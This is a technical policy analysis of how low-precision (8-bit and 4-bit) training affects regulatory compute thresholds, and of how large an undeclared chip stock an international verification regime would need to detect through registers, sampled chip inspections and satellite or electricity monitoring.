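| BF16 (16 bits) | 8 | 7 | About 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP8, E4M3 version | 4 | 3 | 448 |
| FP8, E5M2 version | 5 | 2 | 57,344 |
| FP4, E2M1 version | 2 | 1 | 6 |

BF16 is the usual format for 16-bit training. The 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives, so 2.4 becomes 2 and anything above 6 becomes 6.

Using fewer bits makes a chip faster because each number takes up less memory and bandwidth. The circuits that multiply shorter numbers are also smaller, so designers can fit more of them on a chip. According to Erben and colleagues, speed typically doubles each time the number of bits halves. But a chip only gets this speedup if it has circuits for the format. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that NVIDIA first supported floating-point formats below 8 bits in its Blackwell generation of 2024. An H100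 can store 4-bit numbers but can't multiply them any faster than 8-bit ones.

Developers have long compressed finished models to 8 or 4 bits to make them cheaper to run. Training at low precision is harder because training consists of many small adjustments, and rounding errors can build up over trillions of tokens.

### What keeps low-precision training stable

The main remedy is a scaling factor. Before converting a group of numbers to a low-precision format, the software divides them all by the same factor so that the largest one just fits. After the multiplication, it reverses the scaling. But one unusually large number can make the rest of its group inaccurate. If the largest number in a 4-bit group is 600, the software has to divide everything by 100, and every number below 25 rounds to zero.

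Smaller groups limit the damage. The Chinese company DeepSeek used them to train its language model DeepSeek-V3 mostly at 8 bits. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each group of 128 consecutive activations (the intermediate results passed between the model's layers) had its own scaling factor, as did each 128-by-128 block of parameters. The 4-bit formats use even smaller groups, with one factor for every 16 numbers in NVIDIA's NVFP4 and one for every 32 in MXFP4, an industry standard.

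Adding up the results causes a second problem. Each entry in a matrix multiplication is the sum of thousands of products, and DeepSeek found that its chips kept only about 14 bits of the running total during 8-bit work. In a test with 4,096 products per sum, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the partial sum to the chip's ordinary arithmetic units after every 128 products and continued the addition there at 32 bits.

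They also left the most sensitive steps at 16 or 32 bits. These include the attention operations, which relate the words of a text to one another, and the model's input and output layers. The software keeps a master copy of the parameters at 32 bits, because a single training step changes a parameter so little that the change would often be lost to rounding at 8 bits. Storing this copy means that 8-bit training saves less memory than its name suggests.

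Whether training at lower precision stays stable can depend on how the numbers are scaled. When DeepSeek used one scaling factor for each 128-by-128 block of activation gradients (the signals that carry the model's error back through its layers), a 16-billion-parameter model became unstable in a run of about 300 billion tokens.

At 4 bits, developers also have to keep rounding errors from all going in the same direction. One solution is to round at random, so that 2.4 becomes 2 60% of the time and 3 the other 40%, which makes the average correct. Another is to combine the numbers in a group before rounding, which spreads the size of an outlier over its neighbours. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared combinations of these techniques. The biggest single improvement came mainly from a more accurate way of removing bias from the gradients.

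### The evidence that it works

Before DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit training had a poor reputation. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that earlier methods were not reliable enough to save money, and cites DeepSeek's need for custom software as confirmation. DeepSeek-V3 showed that 8-bit training could work at large scale. The model is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens without having to restart from an earlier version.

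DeepSeek compared 8-bit and 16-bit training on two smaller models, but not on the full model. The 8-bit versions' loss, the error in predicting the next token, stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit versions' loss, which DeepSeek regards as within the normal randomness of training.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), by NVIDIA, describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained at 4-bit precision whose loss stayed close to that of an 8-bit version over 10 trillion tokens. Agrusa and colleagues compared 4-bit training with 16-bit training, a slightly stricter test, on two models, one of them a mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token.

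| Test | Precision | Parameters | Tokens | Compared with | Gap in training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 8-bit | 16 billion | 1.33 trillion | BF16 | Under 0.25% |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 8-bit | 230 billion | About 0.9 trillion | BF16 | Under 0.25% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 4-bit | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | Under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 4-bit | 30 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | Under 0.81% |

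In both of their tests, Agrusa and colleagues kept the last 15% of the model's layers at 16 bits. When they put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model into 4 bits, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. They also found that weaker methods often looked better at first and that the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so results from small, short runs deserve little weight.

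The case for 8-bit training is strong, because a developer has used it for a model among the best of its time. The case for 4-bit training is good but narrower. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold, and the two 1-trillion-token runs took far less, so these comparisons don't establish how large the gap would be at 10^25 FLOP. NVIDIA also sells the chips that make 4-bit training worthwhile, and its staff took part in both 4-bit studies, although Agrusa's co-authors include researchers at an Austrian institute and at Red Hat.

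### How much learning each operation loses

Erben and colleagues state that a model trained at 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained at 16 bits with the same total FLOP. For 4-bit training, Agrusa and colleagues cite a method called Quartet, whose developers separated two kinds of loss. Rounding errors during prediction act like removing some of the model's parameters, while bias in the gradients acts more like removing some of its training data.

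A loss gap can be converted roughly into operations. Scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of many training runs, suggest that doubling the compute of a model of about this size lowers its loss by 2% to 3.5%. If so, making up a 1.2% gap takes about 25% to 50% more operations, so an operation in the 4-bit run is worth about 65% to 80% of one at 16 bits. The figure is about 75% to 85% for the 30-billion-parameter model and more than 90% for DeepSeek's 8-bit tests.

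These figures are approximate, and they treat each run as if it used a single precision throughout, even though some layers stayed at 16 bits. They still show that an operation's value falls by a much smaller proportion than its number of bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 removes three-quarters of the bits but probably reduces how much each operation contributes to training by less than half.

### The peak gain is not the real gain

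DeepSeek-V3 is a good case for comparing a chip's advertised 8-bit speed with the speed a developer gets in practice. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same 16-bit peak speed.

1. At six operations per active parameter per token, training took 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
2. DeepSeek reports 2.788 million chip-hours, which is about 10^10 chip-seconds. Each chip therefore averaged about 330 trillion FLOP/s.
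3. That is about 33% of the chip's 16-bit peak of 990 trillion, but only about 17% of its 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion.

DeepSeek's engineers later reported a measured speed of 385 trillion FLOP/s, or 39% of the 16-bit peak, in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). Their figure is higher mainly because it includes operations that the simple formula leaves out, chiefly in attention. They count about 250 billion operations per token, where the formula gives 222 billion. That comes to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP over the whole run, and dividing by the 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training gives almost exactly 385 trillion per second. Even this higher speed is only 19% of the 8-bit peak.

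Meta's H100s averaged about 400 trillion FLOP/s when they trained Llama 3.1 at 16 bits, so DeepSeek's chips were no faster at 8 bits than Meta's were at 16. DeepSeek's run would still probably have been slower at 16 bits, but nobody has published the comparison. Its H800s were at a disadvantage because their links between chips in the same server run at less than half the speed of the H100's, and a mixture of experts has to send a lot of data between chips. DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks just to handle this traffic.

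Combining an 8-bit peak with a utilisation figure from 16-bit training can make an estimated chip count too low. Assuming 40% of the H800's 8-bit peak, for example, gives about 1,000 chips for DeepSeek-V3, half the real number. Scher and colleagues' two-year figure for 16 H100s assumes 50%, well over twice the share that DeepSeek achieved.

The gap between peak and real gains is wider at 4 bits. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a language model trained in NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens and reports that this was about 20% faster overall than BF16. Only the inputs of certain matrix multiplications used the 4-bit format, while the parameters stayed at 16 bits and their master copy at 32.

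The gain is so small because lower precision speeds up only part of the work. If a share s of training time goes into multiplications that become k times faster, the whole run becomes 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k) times faster. With 60% of the time in those multiplications and a fourfold speed-up, the run is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast multiplications would make it only 2.5 times as fast, because the rest of the work would still take 40% of the original time. Calculating scaling factors and converting numbers also take time. Larger models usually spend more of their time on big matrix multiplications, so they should gain more than Dory did.

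A 20% gain in speed may not make up for the lost learning, since by the rough conversion above, a 4-bit run needs 17% to 50% more operations to match a 16-bit one. Dory's loss gap may differ, because its developers used a different method from Agrusa and colleagues. Even so, 4-bit training does not yet let a developer do the same job with a quarter of the chips.

### What the laws count

President Biden's 2023 order and California's law both count "integer or floating-point operations". Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), refers only to "floating point operations". None of these thresholds counts a low-precision operation as less than a high-precision one. The Act's definition of a floating-point operation sets no minimum number of bits, so operations in the 4-bit formats in the table above count.

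The EU's wording leaves a gap for integers. NVIDIA's chips can multiply both 8-bit integers and 8-bit floating-point numbers, but the EU threshold counts floating-point operations, so on a literal reading integer operations would add nothing to the total. Heim and Koessler advise that the Act should just say "operations". The gap is probably minor for now, because the leading low-precision methods use floating-point formats and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

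Operations are harder to count in more unusual number formats. In the BitNet design, each parameter takes up about one bit, so the chip can replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations that the chip actually performs, and they suggest that the usual six operations per parameter per token could fall to as few as 0.16. But they got that number by dividing six by a 38-fold saving in energy, instead of counting operations as they recommend. Half of the usual six are additions, so removing every multiplication would only reduce the total to three.

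The European Commission's guidelines for AI providers include a hardware-based method, which is the chip-count formula rearranged to give the total. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, published a full calculation by this method for Thomson-1.0-Large, a model that Thomson Reuters built by further training an existing open model, Qwen3.5-397B. The largest stage used 128 B200s for about 12 days:

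128 × 1,021,968 seconds × 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.85 = 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP

With the other stages, the total came to 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. It includes compute from 32 chips used only to grade the model's answers during reinforcement learning, but not Qwen's original training.

The 85% utilisation is well above the usual 20% to 60%. Thomson Reuters measured it on a smaller model and then applied it to the large one. Using 30% throughout would have given less than half the total. The choice of utilisation could decide whether the law applies to a model close to the threshold, but it makes no difference here, because even 100% would give only 7.1 × 10^23.

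Precision affects this calculation through the peak speed. Erben and colleagues say that developers should use the peak for the format they trained in, which is hard to apply to a run like DeepSeek-V3's that mixed formats within every training step. Either peak works if the utilisation is measured against that same peak. DeepSeek-V3's total is 3.3 × 10^24 operations whether one takes 33% of the 16-bit peak or 17% of the 8-bit peak. Combining figures from different formats gives the wrong total, since using 33% with the 8-bit peak doubles it and using 17% with the 16-bit peak halves it.

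A regulator would struggle to notice such an error from the hardware figures alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the EU Act and Biden's order both rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Estimating the total the other way, from the model's size and the amount of training data, would reveal an error of a factor of two, because that method doesn't depend on precision.

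### Counting operations or counting bits

American export controls rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A training threshold could weight operations in the same way, counting an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter.

The next table shows both methods applied to a B200, again with 40% utilisation for 90 days. The 16-bit speed comes from Chen and colleagues, and the other two are based on the assumption that speed doubles each time the number of bits halves.

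| | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| TPP | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| Chips to reach 10^25, plain count | 1,430 | 715 | 357 |
| Operations needed under a bit-weighted 10^25 | 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Chips to reach it, bit-weighted count | 1,430 | 1,430 | 1,430 |

If every operation counts equally, crossing the threshold takes a quarter as many chips at 4 bits as at 16. Weighting each operation by its number of bits removes that difference, because the extra operations needed at 4 bits exactly cancel the extra speed.

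Both results depend on equal utilisation at each precision, which the evidence from DeepSeek-V3 and Dory makes doubtful. If 4-bit training is only 20% faster than 16-bit training in practice, the plain count requires about 1,190 B200s instead of 357. The bit-weighted count would require about 4,760, because a 4-bit run would need four times as many operations to reach the threshold and each chip would be only 1.2 times as fast. The weighted rule would then be much looser for 4-bit training than for 16-bit.

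The cancellation also fails for chips that NVIDIA designed around low precision. Rubin is more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so its TPP at 8 bits is more than twice its TPP at 16. At equal utilisation, a developer would need 804 Rubin GPUs to reach a bit-weighted 10^25 at 16 bits but fewer than 400 at 8 bits.

The plain count overstates how much low-precision training adds to a model's capabilities. It treats a 4-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one, but the loss gaps suggest that it is worth perhaps 65% to 85% as much. The bit-weighted count counts it as only 25%, which is a larger error in the other direction. A developer could perform 3.9 × 10^25 operations at 4 bits and stay below a bit-weighted threshold of 10^25, even though the model would have learned about as much as one trained with 2.5 to 3.3 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits.

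A weighted threshold would therefore give developers a new way to avoid the rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for building a highly capable model without crossing a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller existing model and doing more computation when the model answers questions. Low precision is not among them because it doesn't change a plain count of operations, but it would cut a weighted count by up to three-quarters. Regulators would also need to know which operations ran at which precision, which they couldn't determine from the number of chips or the length of the run.

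Counting all operations equally, whatever their precision, is better for a threshold meant to track a model's abilities. Weighting operations by bit length suits a limit on hardware, because a chip's TPP does not depend on which format its owner says they will use.

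## How small a stock of chips must a verification regime be able to find?

The detection goal is the smallest undeclared stock of chips a verification regime (the inspectors, records and sensors that check a treaty) must be able to find in time. The chip-count formula gives this number when T is the longest time a prohibited run could continue before someone discovered and stopped it.

The table gives the goal in H100s, at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation.

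| Prohibited total | 90 days | 180 days | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 325 | 162 | 40 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 1,620 | 400 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 16,200 | 4,000 |

The first two rows match the bans that Scher et al. and Al Ramiah et al. propose. None of the treaty proposals uses 10^26, but the last row shows what a treaty would gain by adopting it.

T includes the time to respond as well as the time to discover. If inspectors took five months to notice a hidden site and governments took another month to shut it down, T would be 180 days and the goal for 10^25 would be 1,620 H100s. A slow regime therefore has to find smaller stocks than a fast one. The definition is also partly circular, because a smaller stock is harder to find and can run for longer, which lets an even smaller stock reach the threshold.

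Much of the research on verification assumes larger operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. A run on 3,250 H100s for 90 days is about that size, but 400 H100s for two years would fall below it, as would every case in the table's first row.

### How long could a prohibited run last?

One argument for a short T is that long training runs are a poor use of money. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer with a fixed budget who wants the best possible model by a deadline. Buying chips early allows a longer run, but chips bought later are faster for the same price.

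Suppose speed per dollar grows at a continuous rate g. Chips bought L years before the deadline then perform total operations proportional to L × e^(−gL). This total is largest when L = 1/g, so a longer run would perform fewer operations than one that started 1/g years before the deadline on better chips.

Better algorithms and growing budgets are also reasons to wait, so their growth rates are added to that of hardware:

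T = 1 / (g_hardware + g_software + g_spending)

Each g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the longest worthwhile training run would last 3.6 years if only hardware improved, 1.2 years if software improved too, and 6.5 months if spending also grew.

Progress has since sped up. Epoch AI now estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, and that hardware performance per dollar rises by a factor of 1.35 each year. As continuous annual rates, these are ln 3 = 1.10 and ln 1.35 = 0.30, which together give a limit of 8.6 months (range 6.1 to 14.2 months).

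Rising spending shortens the limit further. The compute used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. If better hardware and higher spending account for all of that growth, their combined rate is ln 5 = 1.61, and T is 1 / (1.61 + 1.10) = 0.37 years, or 4.4 months. With fourfold growth, the lower end of the estimate by Erben and colleagues, T is 4.8 months.

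That limit is probably too short, because part of the fivefold growth came from longer runs, which Epoch AI finds have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Removing this part raises the limit to about five months. The formula also assumes that a developer cannot add chips once a run has begun. Epoch AI thinks developers can, with some engineering effort, so it leaves spending out of its main estimate. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer keeps buying new chips during the run but cannot change the algorithm. The limit in this case is 10.2 months at their 2022 growth rates and about six and a half months at today's.

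The next table turns these limits into detection goals. Its last two rows are assumptions about what a treaty might achieve, not forecasts.

| Case | Longest worthwhile run | H100s for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Today's growth in hardware, software and spending | 4.4 months | 2,170 |
| The same, with new chips added during the run | About 6.5 months | 1,480 |
| Today's growth in hardware and software only | 8.6 months | 1,120 |
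| A treaty halves all three continuous growth rates | 8.9 months | 1,080 |
| A treaty holds hardware to 10% a year, software to 25% and spending to 10% | 29 months | 330 |

A treaty that slows progress therefore makes long runs more worthwhile, so its inspectors must be able to find a smaller stock of chips. In the last row, the developer gains so little by waiting that a run of almost two and a half years makes economic sense.

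The limit on training time is also much weaker for a secret developer than for a commercial one. A company that trains for too long loses to a rival that started later, but under an effective ban there may be no such rival. A developer with a fixed stock of hidden chips also can't count on buying better ones next year, so the only reason to delay starting is that software will improve. If software improves threefold a year, the limit is about 11 months. At 25% a year it is four and a half years, and if a treaty stopped algorithmic progress completely there would be no limit.

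The argument also fits the threshold poorly, because a developer who waits for a better algorithm gets a more capable model but still needs just as many chips to reach 10^25 operations. The run-length limit is good evidence of how companies behave without a ban. A regime that enforces a ban should instead set T by how quickly it could discover a run and respond. If it has no strong reason to expect to do both within months, the two-year column is the prudent choice.

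### How accurate must the chip register be?

If a regime keeps a register of who holds each AI chip, the detection goal determines how many chips can be missing from the register. Dividing that number by the world's stock of AI chips gives the share that can be missing.

Koopmanschap and Barten give a total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, based on Epoch AI's data. This number is almost certainly in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI converts each chip by its maximum 8-bit speed, so the total is not a count of physical chips that an inspector could visit. The detection goals above are in H100s, so it is fair to compare them with this total.

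| Undeclared run | Stock needed (H100s) | Share of 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 32,500 | 0.16% |
| 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | 3,250 | 0.016% |
| 10^25 FLOP in two years | 400 | 0.002% |
| 10^24 FLOP in 90 days | 325 | 0.0016% |

A regime relying on the register alone would have to account for all but about one in every 6,200 H100-equivalents to rule out a hidden 90-day run of 10^25 operations.

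Public knowledge falls far short of that. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to a named company. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. The 4.5 million would be enough for nearly 1,400 stocks of 3,250. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could reduce the untraced total to on the order of a million, still enough for about 300 stocks.

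Most of the untraced chips are probably not hidden. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a "significant minority" of computing power to customers outside the groups it tracks by name, and many of them may be ordinary businesses. The figures for traced chips are also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates who owns NVIDIA's chips from the company's statements about its largest customers, analysts' figures and capital spending, not from a list of serial numbers. Its estimate for Google's own chips alone runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a range about 430 times as wide as the 3,250-chip goal. The data also start in 2022, so they leave out A100s and V100s sold before then.

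Such estimates help gauge the size of the problem, but a treaty would need a record of individual chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes one that starts at the factory. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the size that efficient AI training requires. Monitors would count the silicon wafers there and follow them through cutting and packaging. If any went missing, the last holder would be responsible. Each finished chip's serial number would go into a directory with its owner's name, and the owner would have to report any sale or loss.

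Shavit suggests that the system could exempt chips bought by individuals, as long as they are a small fraction of the total. With a goal of 0.016%, that fraction would have to be tiny. Exempting 1% of the present stock would cover about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for more than 60 prohibited runs if one buyer could collect them. Unrecorded breakages and resales raise the same problem. Scattered mistakes matter less than concentrated ones, because a violator has to bring the missing chips together or connect them over a network. But a regulator cannot tell from the register alone whether 3,250 missing chips are scattered or all in one place.

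Chips that already exist are harder to register because nobody tracked them from the factory. Their owners would have to declare them, as governments declare nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) argues that such declarations help even when they are false, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one. Syria, for example, told inspectors that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation-therapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration.

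Concentrated ownership also helps. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They already need to keep track of expensive equipment, so most of the register could come from their records. Registering the remaining 29%, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, would take much more work.

The task gets harder as the world's stock of chips grows. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a total of just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January, and later data give 20.2 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. If it tripled again, 3,250 H100-equivalents would be about 0.005% of it, and after another year of tripling, about 0.002%.

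Counted in physical chips, the allowed error shrinks because the world holds more chips and a violator needs fewer. At the rate found earlier, the number needed to cross a threshold halves about every two years. If the stock's total speed grew ninefold in those two years and the average chip became twice as fast, the number of physical chips would grow 4.5-fold. A violator would then need half as many chips out of a stock 4.5 times as large, which is a ninth of the original share, the same result as in H100-equivalents. Combining the ninefold growth with the halving would count the improvement in chips twice.

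### Why the age of the hidden chips matters

Hidden chips do not get faster when manufacturers release better ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if a regime tracks all new chips from the factory, it only has to find the stocks that existed when the agreement began. The detection goal then depends on the newest chip generation that could have escaped counting.

| Newest generation that escaped | Chips for 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | In 180 days | In two years |
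|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,300 | 5,150 | 1,270 |
| H100 | 3,250 | 1,620 | 400 |
| B200 | 1,430 | 714 | 176 |
| Rubin | 804 | 402 | 99 |

If tracking had begun before NVIDIA released the B200, the two-year goal would have stayed at 400 chips however fast later chips became. If tracking begins after enough Rubin GPUs have disappeared, the goal is 99. Governments could therefore start tracking chips before they agree on any limit to training, and a violator cannot later hide any generation that they register in time.

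The goal stays fixed only if the tracking works. If a violator can steal or divert 99 Rubin GPUs after the agreement begins, the two-year goal falls to 99 chips, even if all earlier stocks were H100s.

A hidden stock of chips can still cross a fixed threshold after the rest of the world has moved to faster ones. If 3,250 H100s still work in 2035, they will still perform 10^25 operations in 90 days. The stock should slowly shrink, since chips break and a secret owner may struggle to replace them. Shavit expects older, untracked chips to become gradually less important as hardware improves, which is reasonable if a rule targets the largest training runs of the day, because those keep growing, but wrong if the threshold is fixed.

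Shavit also recognises that his system cannot reliably detect training runs small enough to be done on untracked chips. By the chip-count formula, a million H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation would perform about 3 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, which exceeds even the 10^27 at which Miotti and Aguirre would prohibit training. This is the worst case, in which one party controls all the chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think might remain unaccounted for. Much of the first register's value therefore depends on reducing the number of unaccounted-for chips.

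### Inspecting a sample of the declared chips

A violator could also train a prohibited model on registered chips. Inspectors would know where those chips are but not what they were used for, and there are far too many to examine them all. Shavit proposes that every chip record its own activity, so that inspectors need to examine only enough chips to find one that took part in the run.

In his design, the chip's built-in software interrupts its work at random moments and copies the part of the model in its memory. The chip stores a hash of this copy, a short code that works like a fingerprint, and the owner keeps the copy itself. The owner must also save a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors later repeat parts of the training to check that they produce the model the chip recorded. They do this on a cluster that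 both sides trust, so the developer does not have to reveal the model or the data.

In a physical inspection, officials examine the chip on site or at a neutral place where the owner sends it. They check its serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit assumes that a government with unlimited access to a chip could defeat its security, but could rarely do so without leaving physical damage.

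Suppose that N of the world's S chips took part in the run. A randomly chosen chip misses the run with probability 1 − N/S, and n independent choices all miss it with probability (1 − N/S)^n. To find at least one of the N chips with probability p, inspectors must therefore examine

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

With N = 3,250, S = 20.2 million and p = 95%, n is about 18,600. The table shows how n rises as N falls.

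| Chips in the run (N) | n for 90% | n for 95% | n for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,500 | 1,430 | 1,860 | 2,860 |
| 3,250 | 14,300 | 18,600 | 28,600 |
| 1,620 | 28,700 | 37,400 | 57,400 |
| 400 | 116,000 | 151,000 | 233,000 |
| 325 | 143,000 | 186,000 | 286,000 |

When N is a small share of S, n is about 3 × S/N for 95% confidence, so halving the number of chips in the run doubles the number of inspections needed.

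The formula uses counts of physical chips on both sides, but the 20.2 million figure is in H100-equivalents. Inspectors could solve this by selecting chips with probability proportional to their speed. A Rubin GPU would then be about four times as likely to be selected as an H100 (by 16-bit speed), and 804 Rubin GPUs would be as easy to detect as 3,250 H100s.

Using fewer chips for longer helps a violator greatly with a hidden stock, but gains almost nothing here. Detecting a run on 3,250 H100s for 90 days requires 18,600 inspections, or 207 a day. Detecting a run on 400 H100s for two years requires 151,000, which is also 207 a day. Because the records stay on the chips, inspectors get another chance to find them with each additional month. Shavit calculates that stretching a run up to a hundredfold lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Spreading the run over more chips for a shorter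 time does not help either, because the total number of recorded copies stays the same and more chips contain one.

Inspectors examining 207 chips a day would check about 75,500 a year. Shavit supposes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 a year, so this would take about 76 inspectors. His own estimate for a run of about this size is higher, at 232, because he assumed full utilisation and a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear material around the world, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. If the world's chip stock tripled twice more, the 76 would rise to about 680. A threshold of 10^24 would require about 755 inspectors even without that growth.

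Checking a single company is much easier. If it owns 100,000 H100s and used 3,250 of them for a prohibited run, a random sample of 91 would catch it with 95% probability. Inspectors would sample the whole world's stock at once because several companies could each contribute a few chips to the same run, perhaps on their government's orders.

### What the sampling numbers assume about the records

The simple formula assumes that every chip in the run contains an incriminating record. Shavit's full version replaces N/S with (N/S) × (1 − e^(−f × t)), where f is the average number of copies a chip records per day and t is the number of days between inspection rounds. He suggests one copy every ten days. With monthly inspections, about 95% of the chips in a run would then contain a record, and the number of inspections needed would rise from 18,600 to about 19,600. If chips recorded a copy once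 every hundred days, 26% would contain one, and inspectors would need about 72,000 inspections. More frequent copies would reduce the number of inspections but interrupt training more often.

A copy made before the run crosses the threshold does not prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. Shavit's guarantee therefore applies only to runs of at least twice the limit. For the guarantee to begin at 10^25 operations, a regime has to treat 5 × 10^24 as its target, which roughly doubles the number of inspections per year.

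Several parts of the system do not exist yet. The most serious gap is the lack of a reliable way to check transcripts. Researchers have proposed ways for a developer to prove how it trained a model, but others have found ways to fake the proof. Shavit needs a method that works even against a government willing to spend more on faking the proof than on the original training. The chips also have to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until they can, he would leave some chips outside the system, so it could not verify what those chips had done. Many chips already sold lack the security features the design requires.

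Without trustworthy records, an inspector who opened a server would learn only what its chips were doing that day, and 18,600 inspections would no longer give 95% confidence. The sampling arithmetic is sound, but developers and governments would still have to build the system it describes.

Even perfect records would not help inspectors find undeclared chips, because a sample drawn from a register can't include a chip that isn't in it, whether the sample is 18,600 chips or the whole list. The IAEA also had this problem with nuclear material. According to Baker, it originally concentrated on the facilities that governments declared and repeatedly failed to detect others. After Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite the inspections, governments greatly strengthened the system, including by giving inspectors more access to undeclared sites.

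## Can a stock that small be found?

Searching for buildings would probably not find a stock that small. The best public evidence suggests that satellites can detect a data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, if nobody has tried to hide it, but 3,250 H100s can perform 10^25 operations in 90 days. A verification regime would therefore have to rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory and on information from people who know about a secret project.

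### What is visible at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten examined the main search methods at several facility sizes. Much of their analysis is about heat. AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and satellites can photograph the outdoor cooling equipment that removes it.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or very large chiller plants | Large industrial sites and the biggest cryptocurrency mines |
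| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | 335 to 1,325 data centres, plus smelters, paper mills and large hospital campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus millions of American businesses |

The data centre counts are worldwide and come from a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim. Pilz and Heim thought their figure for sites above 10 MW was probably too low because it left out many Chinese and company-owned facilities.

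A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for a building of its size. The chips fit in about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents lacks that clue, because cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. Smaller sites normally use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

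Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites and from more angles, but they also see only the outside of a building, and a government can refuse to let them fly over.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider infrared imaging particularly promising because computing hardware gives off so much heat. According to DataCentreNews UK, the satellite company SatVu offers thermal images, taken by day and night, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. At that resolution, a 2,000-square-metre building covers about 160 pixels, while a 12-metre container is only three or four pixels long. Even a much sharper image might not identify a small data centre, because many ordinary buildings give off as much heat.

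Electricity records provide a separate clue, because a data centre's demand stays nearly flat while most commercial buildings use much less power at some times of day than at others. An electricity company can see a steady 10 MW load, but it can't tell from the load alone whether the customer is training AI. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines with a similar pattern, some using up to 500 MW. A 0.1 MW load doesn't stand out from those of ordinary businesses. The method also requires the electricity company's cooperation, unless a foreign government obtains the records by espionage.

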